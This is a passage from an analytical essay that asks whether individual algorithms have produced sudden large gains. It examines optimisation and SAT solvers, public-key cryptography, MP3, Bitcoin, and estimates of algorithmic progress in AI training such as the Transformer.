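The tenfold gain from CPLEX 6.5 is well short of a hundredfold, but the gain was greater on hard problems. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of CPLEX 5.0 (1997) with CPLEX 8.0 (2002). The average speed-up over 758 models was about 12-fold, but it was 528-fold on models that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Version 6.5 accounts for only part of that gain, since the comparison covers five years of releases. Still, the comparison suggests that the speed-up from 6.5 may have been close to a hundredfold for users with the hardest problems.

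The averages depend on how one combines the models. Multiplying the gains from each release in Bixby's test gives an improvement of over 29,000-fold from 1991 to 2007. Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of the same versions directly on 1,734 models and found a 67.9-fold improvement. His figure is too low because the first version, CPLEX 1.2, ran out of time on most models, and its true times would have been longer. Bixby's may overstate the improvement any one user saw. Each of his comparisons between successive versions leaves out the models that neither could solve, so the set of models changes from one comparison to the next, and no single model need have gained from every release.

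*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby also had a commercial interest in the result. But it notes that the time limit made the early versions look better than they were, so his estimates are conservative in that respect.

The tenfold jump at version 6.5 was modest when measured in years of progress. Hardware improving by 40% a year would take about seven years to deliver the same gain. Solver software was also improving, by 30% a year on Lodi's figures or 90% a year on Bixby's, so the jump equals two to four years of combined hardware and software progress.

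CPLEX 6.5 was also not a single advance, because it combined many ideas whose effects overlap. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits the progress of integer solvers generally to decades of small improvements rather than any one technique. Integer programming also stayed in the same complexity class. *Operational Research* (2023) describes a family of "market split" problems, discovered at about the same time, that were especially hard for these methods. On ordinary industrial problems, however, the gains grew with difficulty. CPLEX 5.0 needed nearly 490,000 cases to solve one supply-chain model, while CPLEX 11 needed 12.

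### From 2001 to GPU solvers

Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 on one modern computer. For each problem they took the fastest solver from each period, since users could have chosen it. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new software was about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for integer programs. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period, so the total speed-ups were roughly 180-fold and 1,000-fold. Software alone improved by 12% a year for linear programs and 22% a year for integer programs.

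These averages leave out the biggest change. Of 240 integer problems in a standard collection, there were 149 that no old solver could solve in a full day, even on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on them. Koch and colleagues decline to express this as a speed-up because the figure would depend on the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems. By changing those two settings, they got overall gains on the same collection ranging from 37-fold to 8,125-fold.

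The collection may also favour new solvers because their developers tune them on it. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which an old version of CPLEX reached the top of a public benchmark after researchers adjusted its settings to suit the test problems.

As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. Simplex and interior-point methods solve systems of equations at every step, which GPUs do poorly when most of the coefficients are zero. To get around this, researchers returned to a simpler type of algorithm that only multiplies the table of coefficients by a list of numbers at each step. It needs far more steps, but GPUs can do each one very quickly. PDLP, a 2021 solver from a Google-led team, made this approach accurate enough to be useful, and others then moved it to GPUs. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) lists Gurobi and several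 other established solvers that now offer a GPU version.

*Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reports solving a linear program with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. PDLP had taken 21 hours to solve it on a conventional computer with 32 processor cores. On the eight problems that both programs solved, the speed-up ranged from about 7-fold to 420-fold.

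Most of this gain comes from hardware, since Deza and colleagues compare eight of the fastest chips available with one ordinary machine, and both programs use the same family of algorithms. Lu and Tang describe an early GPU solver's performance on standard benchmarks as comparable to that of commercial solvers. Huang and colleagues report that GPU solvers typically give less precise answers. They also see little prospect of GPUs speeding up the search in integer programming, because each case needs different calculations. For now, GPU solvers mainly benefit people whose linear programs are too large for the older methods.

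### Logic solvers

A logic solver can answer questions such as whether any input could make a chip add two numbers wrongly. Engineers translate the chip and the error into a long list of rules about statements that are either true or false. If some combination of true and false values satisfies all the rules, it describes a bug, and if none does, that bug can't occur. Deciding whether such a combination exists is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

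Older solvers guessed that one statement was true, worked out the consequences, guessed again, and went back to the latest guess whenever they reached a contradiction. This can waste a lot of time. For example, if statements *A* and *B* can't both be true, but the solver guesses *A*, makes 20 unrelated guesses, and then tries *B*, it may go through a million combinations of the unrelated guesses before it reconsiders *A*.

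Conflict-driven learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996 in a solver called GRASP, avoids the waste. When the solver hits a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a rule against that combination, in this case "not both *A* and *B*". The solver can then jump back past the unrelated guesses, and it never tries that combination again.

In 2001, a team at Princeton University presented Chaff, a solver that made learning much faster in practice. Solvers spent most of their time checking which rules a new guess affected. Chaff watched only two statements in each rule and ignored the rule until one of them failed. When guessing, it also gave priority to statements that had appeared in recent contradictions. Its developers reported that it was 10 to 100 times faster than earlier solvers, including GRASP, on difficult problems.

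Chaff is therefore closer to the hundredfold criterion than CPLEX 6.5 is, and it relied on only two or three ideas. Progress since then has been steadier, with software improving performance about as much as hardware did over two decades. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware.

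Chip companies had good reason to be interested in SAT solvers. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. Researchers showed in 1999 that SAT solvers could search for errors in hardware designs, and after Chaff such tools became a normal part of chip design. Their savings are hard to estimate, because engineers already had simulation and other methods of proof, and nobody can count the bugs that would otherwise have reached customers. To be worth $1 billion a year by 2005, SAT solvers would have had to prevent the equivalent of more than one Pentium flaw every year, which seems unlikely.

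### What better plans were worth

Companies have published figures for savings from linear and integer solvers, usually compared with an earlier way of planning. In 1992, for example, Delta Air Lines began using a model called Coldstart to decide which type of aircraft should fly each of its 2,500 daily domestic flights. Its developers wrote in the journal *Interfaces* in 1994 that they expected it to save $300 million over three years. They said that recent advances in algorithms and hardware had made problems of this size solvable for the first time.

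Delta's use of Coldstart is probably the best evidence that Karmarkar's discovery had a large economic effect, because Coldstart's first step was an interior-point program. The expected saving is a little over $200 million a year in today's money. A few more airlines with similar gains would bring the total to $1 billion. But the figure was a forecast, faster computers were responsible for some of the gain, and Delta started eight years after Karmarkar's announcement.

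Electricity markets provide the clearest evidence for integer solvers. Every day a grid operator must make a yes-or-no decision about whether to switch on each power station. Operators used an approximate method because integer programming took too long. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, switched its day-ahead market to integer programming in 2004 and estimated that this saved about $60 million a year. As other operators followed, staff at the federal energy regulator estimated the combined saving at more than $500 million a year.

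Those savings came from moving to a better method, so the counterfactual is reasonably clear. Larger claims are less useful. For example, MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, reported benefits of $2.1–3.0 billion for 2007 to 2010, but these include gains from running many companies' power stations as a single pool.

PJM made the change six years after CPLEX 6.5, and the whole industry took more than a decade. Operators had to rewrite their market software, test it and satisfy regulators. Other industries may have moved faster, and their savings between 1998 and 2002 could have added up to $1 billion a year, but no full account exists. IBM agreed to buy ILOG, which owned CPLEX, for about $340 million in 2008, but that price is a poor measure of those savings because most of the benefit from a solver goes to the companies that use it.

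### The scorecard for solvers

As before, the trend row assumes hardware that improves by 40% a year, except where it says otherwise.

| Criterion | Simplex (1947) | Interior-point (1984) | CPLEX 6.5 (1998) | GPU linear solvers (2020s) | SAT: learning and Chaff (1996–2001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Unclear: no earlier general method in use | Pass on large problems | Probably pass: larger gains on harder problems | Unclear | Pass on many industrial problems |
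| Speed-up | Unclear: nothing to compare | Fail: 50-fold claimed, less in lasting use | Fail: about 10-fold on average | Unclear: 7- to 420-fold on huge problems, mostly from hardware | Unclear: 10- to 100-fold for Chaff |
| Single advance | Pass | Fail: the successful versions combined several ideas | Fail: many ideas in one release | Fail | Probably fail: two steps, five years apart |
| Trend | Unclear: no earlier trend | Unclear: 12 years if the claim was right | Fail: 7 years, or 2 to 4 with software trends included | Unclear | Unclear: 7 to 14 years for Chaff |
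| Economic impact | Fail: commercial after 13 years | Probably fail: large for airlines, but after 8 years | Unclear: best-documented savings came after 2004 | Unclear: too recent | Probably fail |
| Viability (weaker) | Pass: exact planning of large operations | Unclear: simplex codes caught up | Probably pass: integer programming for non-specialists | Unclear | Probably pass: automatic proofs about chip designs |

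CPLEX 6.5 has the strongest economic case of the five, but it would count only if the reader accepts a tenfold average speed-up, treats one product as one advance and allows ten years for the savings to appear. Chaff meets the speed criterion more easily, but its economic case is weaker because its users were a few chip companies, which gained mostly protection against rare disasters.

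## Algorithms that made new activities possible

The FFT and the solvers did existing calculations faster. Other algorithms on the commenter's 2018 list made new activities possible, so they are mainly candidates for the weaker criterion, viability. Public-key cryptography let strangers agree on a secret over an open line for the first time. MP3 compression made it practical to send music over the early internet, and Bitcoin let people keep a shared record of payments without a bank.

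### Pricing the closest substitute

Even a new activity replaces something. Someone assessing the algorithm behind it can ask what people would have used without the algorithm, how much more that would have cost them, and how many years passed between the invention and the first large revenue.

Economists have rarely done this for algorithms. In Stack Overflow's *Forget Moore's Law. Algorithms drive technology forward*, an interviewer asked Neil Thompson, who led the MIT survey of textbook algorithms, which algorithms matter most for industry's productivity. He said he and his colleagues didn't know yet.

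A study released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the economic impact of its Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common method for scrambling data, at $250 billion over 20 years. Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, doubts that the benefits reach even billions, because he thinks he and his fellow cryptographers would have come up with another replacement for the older standard, triple-DES, and that people would have used it. In any case, none of the $250 billion counts towards public-key cryptography, because AES only works for people who already share a key.

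### Public-key cryptography

The commenter thought public-key cryptography was the most likely example on his list. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other secret messages first had to share a key, a number that both scrambles and unscrambles the text. They could meet, or send the key by a trusted courier as banks and governments did. A group of 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys for every pair to have its own.

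In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to agree on a key while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. It works with remainders, and small numbers are enough to show the steps:

1. Anna and Ben openly agree to use the numbers 5 and 23.
2. Anna secretly picks 7. She calculates 5^7 = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 17.
3. Ben secretly picks 3. He calculates 5^3 = 125, divides by 23 and sends Anna the remainder, 10.
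4. Anna raises Ben's 10 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 14.
5. Ben raises Anna's 17 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and also gets 14.

Both have found the remainder when 5^(7×3) is divided by 23, which is 14, so they can use 14 as their key. The eavesdropper has heard 5, 23, 17 and 10, but she needs one of the secret powers to find the key. With numbers this small, she can try every possible power. Real systems often use a prime of more than 600 digits in place of 23. Anna and Ben then need a few thousand multiplications each, while the best published methods for recovering a secret power would take ordinary computers far longer than anyone could wait.

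Anna still can't be sure that she is talking to Ben and not to an impostor between them. In 1978, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published a method, now known as RSA, that lets her check. Each user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message so that only the private key can unscramble it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can then check who sent it.

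Faster computers would not have solved the problem, because they would have helped the eavesdropper as much as anyone else. Another way to manage keys is for each person to share a single key with a trusted centre, which gives any two people a fresh key when they want to talk. A group of 1,000 people then needs 1,000 long-term keys. A card company could have run such a centre for online shopping and posted a key to each customer, much as it posted cards and PINs. At a dollar a letter, posting keys to ten million customers would have cost $10 million. Customers would have had to wait for the post, and the centre could have read their messages, but neither drawback would have ruled out online shopping. French households were already ordering goods from home in the 1980s through Minitel, which used a closed network run by the state telephone company.

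The economic gains also came late. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found the main ideas in secret between 1970 and 1974 but made little use of them. In the late 1980s, the US government put public-key methods into secure telephones, and some office software used them to protect messages. Online shops also needed the web, browsers, and firms that would vouch that a public key belonged to a particular shop. Netscape built public-key encryption into its browser in the mid-1990s. Radack (1998), in a bulletin for NIST, still wrote that the full benefits of electronic commerce would come only when users had enough trust in the security of their information. The US Census Bureau first measured online retail sales for the last quarter of 1999, 23 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, and put them at about $5 billion.

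Public-key cryptography must now be worth well over $1 billion a year, even compared with mailing keys to everyone. But for most of its first two decades, few people had a reason to communicate secretly with strangers by computer.

### How MP3 makes a recording smaller

A CD stores 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second for each of two stereo channels, with 16 bits per measurement. That comes to 44,100 × 16 × 2 = 1,411,200 bits per second, or about 1,411 kilobits. An MP3 file commonly uses 128 kilobits, so it is about 11 times smaller. (Noll (2000), in *MPEG Digital Audio Coding Standards*, gives a factor of 12, which fits studio sound at 48,000 measurements per second better than it fits a CD.)

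Most of the saving comes from masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide quieter ones close to it in pitch or time. Storing a measurement with fewer bits rounds it more coarsely, which adds a faint noise that listeners can't hear if the music masks it.

In *MP3 and AAC Explained*, Brandenburg, one of MP3's main developers, describes how the encoder, the program that makes the file, works. It divides the sound into 576 narrow bands of pitch and estimates how much noise the music would hide in each part of the range. It then rounds the values and gives the most common results the shortest codes. If the result takes too many bits, the encoder rounds more coarsely. If the noise in some part of the range becomes audible, it rounds less coarsely there and checks the number of bits again. At low bit rates there may be no setting that satisfies both tests, so the encoder has to stop and leave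 a flaw that people might hear.

When a sudden sound such as a castanet click follows a silence, the rounding noise spreads over the whole block of sound the encoder is working on, including the silent part, and listeners may hear a faint echo before the click. The encoder therefore switches to shorter blocks at such moments.

Playing the file takes much less work than making it, because the player only has to turn the codes back into sound and doesn't need a model of human hearing.

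### Forty years of smaller files

MP3 was one step in a long series of advances in audio compression. In the 1970s Dieter Seitzer, a professor in Erlangen, wanted to send music over telephone lines. *30 years of MP3* (Haas, 2020) reports that patent examiners at first rejected his application because they thought this was impossible at such low bit rates. His student Karlheinz Brandenburg took up the problem, and in early experiments encoding a single sample could take hours. According to *The mp3 History*, published by Fraunhofer IIS, the German research institute that led the work, the team had a system that compressed music in real time in 1987 and two improved methods by 1991.

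Other developers were at a similar stage. Sony and Dolby were working on their own formats, and the international standards group MPEG received 14 proposals for audio coding. MPEG merged them into four and ended up with three related formats, Layers I, II and III, the last of which is MP3. It finished the technical work in December 1991.

| Format | Kilobits per second, stereo | Reduction from CD |
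|---|---|---|
| CD (early 1980s) | 1,411 | – |
| NICAM, for television sound (1980s) | 728 | 1.9-fold |
| Layer I (1991) | 384 | 3.7-fold |
| Layer II (1991) | 192 | 7-fold |
| Layer III, or MP3 (1991) | 128 | 11-fold |
| AAC (1997) | About 90 | 16-fold |
| Best current formats | 20 or less | At least 70-fold |

The figures for the three layers are Noll's, and the AAC figure comes from Brandenburg's estimate that AAC needs about 70% of MP3's bit rate. The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because it is for sound that is good but not indistinguishable from the original. *Perceptual Audio Coding* (Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues, 2025) rates MP3 lower than Noll does. It estimates that MP3 needs 192 kilobits to be indistinguishable from the original and is only good at 128.

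Herre and colleagues report that the first generation of audio formats needed 128 to 256 kilobits per second for good quality. Reducing that to 20 kilobits per second in about 33 years is an improvement of 6–8% a year. They single out one advance from this period as a major breakthrough. The file stores only the lower frequencies, plus one or two kilobits per second of hints for each channel, which the player uses to rebuild the higher frequencies. A format standardised in 2003 used this method to give quite good stereo at 48 kilobits per second, a little over half of what AAC had needed.

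The same comparison shows that MP3 in particular made little difference. Anyone without it could have used Layer II, whose files were 50% larger. If modems and hard disks improved by 40% a year, they would have made up the difference in a little over a year. At that rate, making up the difference between MP3 and uncompressed CD sound would have taken about seven years.

### When ordinary computers could play MP3s

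The commenter suspected that fast decoding software caused MP3's sudden change, at a time when ordinary processors already had plenty of power to spare. Processors in the early 1990s did not have that spare power. In a mid-1990s FAQ, Fraunhofer IIS reported how its own player, WinPlay3, performed on Intel chips. A Pentium could play full-quality stereo in real time. The fastest 486 on the list, from the previous generation, managed only mono output, and the slowest could not play a full-quality file at all. Intel introduced the Pentium in 1993, more than a year after MPEG finished its technical work, and many people kept their older computers for years after that.

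The same was true of video. *MPEG Choices for PCs Abound* (1995), an article in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, explained that MPEG's video format had been too demanding for 386 and 486DX chips, but that steady gains in processor speed were making it feasible.

Better software did lower the requirement somewhat. Bellard's *A Patch for mpg123 on 486DX PCs* offers a modified player that could play full-quality stereo on the fastest 486 chips and almost could on the one where WinPlay3 had failed. That gain is roughly one step in Intel's product range. The commenter was right that decoding on ordinary computers was a real threshold, but computers crossed it mainly because of better hardware.

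People also had to download the files. A four-minute song from a CD would have taken over three hours to download with a 28.8-kilobit modem, while an MP3 took 18 minutes. Brandenburg lists other things that helped, including sound cards, fast internet access at universities and businesses, and drives that could write CDs. He counted on processors getting faster, as Haas describes, and looked for uses outside broadcasting after Layer II had won that market.

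Use then grew much faster than the algorithm improved, causing an upheaval for record companies. Winamp, a free MP3 player for Windows, came out in 1997 and had 60 million users by 2001. The file-sharing service Napster opened in June 1999 and had around 80 million registered users at its peak, before a court order led to its closure in 2001. Over the same period, the best widely available alternative to MP3 used about 30% fewer bits.

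Fraunhofer IIS had paying customers long before that, selling equipment to radio stations while MP3 was still in development. The equipment let stations send recordings between studios over the ordinary digital telephone network instead of renting expensive dedicated lines. This saved them money, but the market was small, and many large electronics companies showed no interest. Portable players went on sale in 1998. By 2004 Apple's iPod alone brought in over $1 billion a year, and Germans spent about €1.5 billion on MP3 players and related products in 2008. Some of the benefit to listeners came at the expense of record companies and musicians, since listeners didn't pay for much of the music on Napster.

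### Bitcoin

Digital money is easy to copy, so somebody has to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this by keeping the accounts. If strangers on the internet kept the accounts jointly by voting, one person could pose as a million voters. Earlier methods for reaching agreement between computers avoided this problem by using a fixed list of participants.

In 2008 a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed a way round this problem. Users announce their payments to a network of computers. Some of the computers, called miners, collect recent payments into a block and look for a number that, when combined with the block and put through a standard scrambling function, gives a result below a set target. Miners can find such a number only by trial and error. The first to succeed adds the block to the chain of earlier ones and earns new coins. Everyone treats the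 chain that took the most computation as the true record. To change an old payment, a cheat has to redo the computation for its block and all later ones, faster than the honest miners can extend the chain. Inventing extra identities doesn't help, because a miner's chance of adding the next block depends on its computing power.

Bitcoin started in January 2009. In May 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, which valued a coin at less than half a cent. The total value of all bitcoins first reached $1 billion in March 2013 and $1 trillion in February 2021.

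These figures are hard to compare with a saving of $1 billion a year because they are the price of a stock of assets, and most of that price reflects what buyers hope others will pay later. Miners' annual income passed $1 billion in 2017, but that is what the system costs to run rather than what people gain from it.

Bitcoin is even harder to call a speed-up. A bank's database can record a payment with very little computation, while Bitcoin's miners use as much electricity as a medium-sized country and their network handles only a few payments per second. Faster computers don't raise that rate, because the software adjusts the difficulty so that a new block takes about ten minutes to find. The waste is deliberate, because it makes the record expensive to forge.

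For most payments, the closest substitute for Bitcoin is a bank transfer or a card, which is usually better. People who wanted to avoid banks could already use cash or private online currencies such as e-gold, which opened in 1996. US authorities prosecuted the company behind e-gold in 2007. Bitcoin's advantage over e-gold was that it had no company behind it for authorities to prosecute.

### Two that can be dismissed

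The commenter also listed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. For example, a buyer can prove that they can afford a payment without showing their balance. Researchers introduced these proofs in the 1980s, but their main commercial use so far is in cryptocurrencies. Proving that a calculation was done correctly usually takes far more computation than doing the calculation.

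Polynomial identity testing plugs random numbers into two algebraic formulas to check whether they are always equal. This can be enormously faster than multiplying the formulas out, but the test is mostly used inside other algorithms, and no industry was held back by not having it.

### The scorecard for new activities

| Criterion | Public-key cryptography | MP3 | Bitcoin's consensus method |
|---|---|---|---|
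| Growth | Not applicable: no earlier method did the job | Fail: files shrink by a similar factor whatever their length | Not applicable |
| Speed-up | Not applicable | Fail: 11-fold smaller files, with more computation | Fail: far slower than a bank's database |
| Single advance | Probably pass: two closely related papers in two years | Fail: one of a series of formats | Pass: known parts, but one new combination |
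| Trend | Unclear: nothing earlier to measure | Fail: about 7 years over CD, about 1 over Layer II | Unclear: nothing earlier to measure |
| Economic impact | Fail: about 20 years | Fail: roughly 8 to 13 years after the format was finished | Probably fail: coins worth $1 billion after 4 years, but no such annual benefit |
| Viability (weaker) | Pass, though posted keys and closed networks could have done part of the job | Pass for audio compression as a whole, fail for MP3 alone | Pass |

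### Sudden usefulness or years of small use

Someone who expects a fast takeoff could apply the viability argument to AI itself, which might be nearly useless until it crosses some threshold and then become useful for everything at once.

These cases mostly support the slow view, because different users had different thresholds. A radio station renting dedicated lines found audio compression worthwhile even when the compression required a rack of special equipment, while a student found it worthwhile only when it ran on a computer he already owned. Governments wanted telephones secured by public-key cryptography years before anyone wanted to buy books online. Each user may have gone from no use to heavy use in a day, but users did so at different times, so everyone else had years of warning from the early ones.

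Napster is the best evidence for the fast view. It spread in two years because the music files, players and internet connections it needed already existed. If nobody had invented audio compression until 1999, the arrival of compression might have looked like the jump the commenter had in mind. But MPEG had received 14 proposals ten years earlier, so such a long delay was very unlikely.

Bitcoin probably arrived later than it could have. Digital signatures, hash functions and puzzles that take a known amount of computation were all available by the late 1990s, as were computers and networks that could have run it. Yet its users took more than four years to bid the coins up to a total value of $1 billion, because people had to be persuaded that bitcoins were worth anything.

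## AI training methods tested

Training a large AI model is a well-defined calculation, and companies already spend heavily on it, so a much faster method could quickly be worth a lot of money. The model is a neural network, which does a long series of simple calculations using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, a computer gives it passages of text, checks how well it predicts each next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. A large training run uses thousands of chips for months, and developers have spent years looking for ways to reduce the computation.

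Five of their advances could be the kind of example Christiano asked for. They are the Transformer network design, the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, training from human feedback, reasoning models, and the cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### How to measure training efficiency

An AI model can be anywhere from useless to excellent, unlike a sorting program, which either sorts the list or fails. Researchers therefore choose a level of performance, such as a score on a standard test, and compare how much computation the old and new methods need to reach it. If the old method needs ten times as much, the new one has a tenfold gain.

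*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, explains the idea with a graph of performance against the logarithm of training computation, where each method is a rising line. Some improvements shift the line sideways, which gives the same gain at every size. Others make it steeper, so the gain grows as models get larger. A steeper line is the nearest equivalent in AI training to a better complexity class, because the computation needed grows more slowly as the target performance rises.

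The first well-known estimate came from OpenAI's 2020 paper *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which found that matching AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, took 44 times less computation after seven years, a gain of about 72% a year. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's forum post, remarks that this gain came with "No big-O breakthrough", meaning no change of complexity class. Later estimates were higher. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses about 2.5-fold a year for computer vision, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the gain for language at about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.

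### Why current estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assume that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. This has the same effect as multiplying the computation by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

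Small errors in *k* change the estimated gain a lot because *k* divides the exponent. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a gain of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues lack the data to test whether *k* changes over time, so they assume that it stays the same and that improvements only shift the line.

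MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast other developers catch up after one reaches a given capability level. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The median efficiency gain was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

These lines depend on very few models, and one of them implies a gain of 30,000-fold a year. In an even stranger case cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training computation, which implies a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year. A commenter on the MIRI post objected that the post's result relied on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly made up for inefficient methods by using more computation. The author left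 out both models and got gains of 16-fold and 44-fold.

Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training computation. That is a thirtyfold reduction, not counting the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depends on. Distillation helps others reproduce an ability with less computation, but it doesn't help the first developer reach it.

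Much of the measured progress may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold reduction expected if the two effects multiplied.

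| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public methods and data | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including later stages | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around the author's best guess of 20 |

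At sixfold a year, the field achieves a hundredfold gain in about two and a half years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, describes a slower case. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. A recent program called nanochat can train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The essay roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code better suited to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. The last three multiply to a hundredfold gain, which took seven years and many separate improvements.

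### The Transformer

Until 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, mostly of a type called the LSTM. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and updates a summary of the text so far, which has a fixed size even for a long passage. It can't start on a word until it has finished the previous one, so it makes poor use of chips designed to do thousands of calculations at once.

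In June 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, which does not use the running summary. For each word, it calculates how relevant the other words are and draws more information from the more relevant ones, a process called attention. Since the whole text is available during training, the computer can work on all the words at once. But a passage twice as long has four times as many pairs of words to compare, so the Transformer's running time grows faster with text length than the LSTM's. By that measure, the Transformer is in a worse complexity class.

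Google tested the Transformer on translation. The smaller of its two versions translated English into German better than Google's existing recurrent system, with about a seventh of the training computation. It also beat a combination of several recurrent models that had taken 55 times as much computation to train. The saving was smaller relative to a system with a different design that Facebook had published a month earlier, which took about three times as much computation as the Transformer. Since the Transformer also scored higher in each comparison, these ratios understate the gain somewhat.

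*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the required performance increased. In the experiments, each network's error, after subtracting a minimum that no model can avoid, fell as a power of the computation *C*. If this error falls as *C*^(−*α*) for the LSTM and *C*^(−*β*) for the Transformer, an LSTM needs computation proportional to *C*^(*β*/*α*) to match a Transformer trained with *C*. Because *β* is larger than *α*, the Transformer's advantage grows as *C*^(*β*/*α* − 1) for as long as both patterns hold.

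Extending the pattern to the sizes of 2017 gives a modern Transformer a 77-fold advantage. The original design would have gained somewhat less, and other researchers have estimated a 20- to 60-fold advantage for that period. The estimated advantage of an early Transformer at the sizes of 2023 is 352-fold.

The MIT researchers also tested later improvements by removing them and retraining the model. These included better ways of marking word order, keeping numbers in a workable range and adjusting the parameters. Most gave less than a twofold gain, and their benefit did not grow with model size. The gains also overlapped, so their combined effect was smaller than their product. For a small model, multiplying the separate gains, including the Transformer's, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

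The team can account for a roughly 3,360-fold gain over the whole period from 2012 to 2023. The Transformer contributes 72% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally.

The 2023 figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 operations to the scale of a typical notable model of 2023, which used about 10^22. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, which illustrates how much small changes in the measured exponents affect the result. LSTMs might also do better if developers spent as long tuning large ones as they have spent on Transformers.

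A 77-fold gain equals about 13 years of hardware progress at 40% a year. Software was improving too, and without the Transformer, the MIT team's figures leave a software gain of about 10-fold in 11 years, or 23% a year. At these rates, hardware and software together would have taken about eight years to produce a 77-fold gain. The usual estimate of threefold a year for software is a poor measure of the earlier trend because it includes the Transformer.

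### Gains that grow with the size of the model

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a thought experiment to show how one invention can look like steady progress. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then spent seven years making them larger without improving the design. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold in that time, the standard method would record algorithmic progress of 39% a year. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a smooth efficiency curve may partly reflect steady growth in computation and is weak evidence that AI advances through many small discoveries.

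The Transformer's advantage grew with size, which also made its arrival less sudden than the jump the LessWrong commenter feared. It could run on 2017 hardware, but much of its advantage appeared only as developers bought more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which the computation available for training limits how much better algorithms can increase an AI's abilities. In that case, even a much better algorithm would achieve little until someone built a bigger computer.

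But the size of the jump depends on when the discovery happens. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2023, and developers had spent just as much on LSTMs in the meantime, the switch would have brought a 352-fold gain at once, well above the hundredfold criterion. A similar design might still be undiscovered today, with computers large enough to exploit it already running.

Researchers could overlook such a design because it might perform the same as or worse than existing ones in small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. It seemed to offer little when a researcher introduced it in 2019, because memory was not a problem for small models, but developers later used it in several large models.

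Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, replies that researchers can run a series of small experiments and extrapolate. Josephson agrees but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips. A large gain is therefore less likely to go unnoticed for years, at least if the idea resembles something the companies are already testing.

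### The Chinchilla rule

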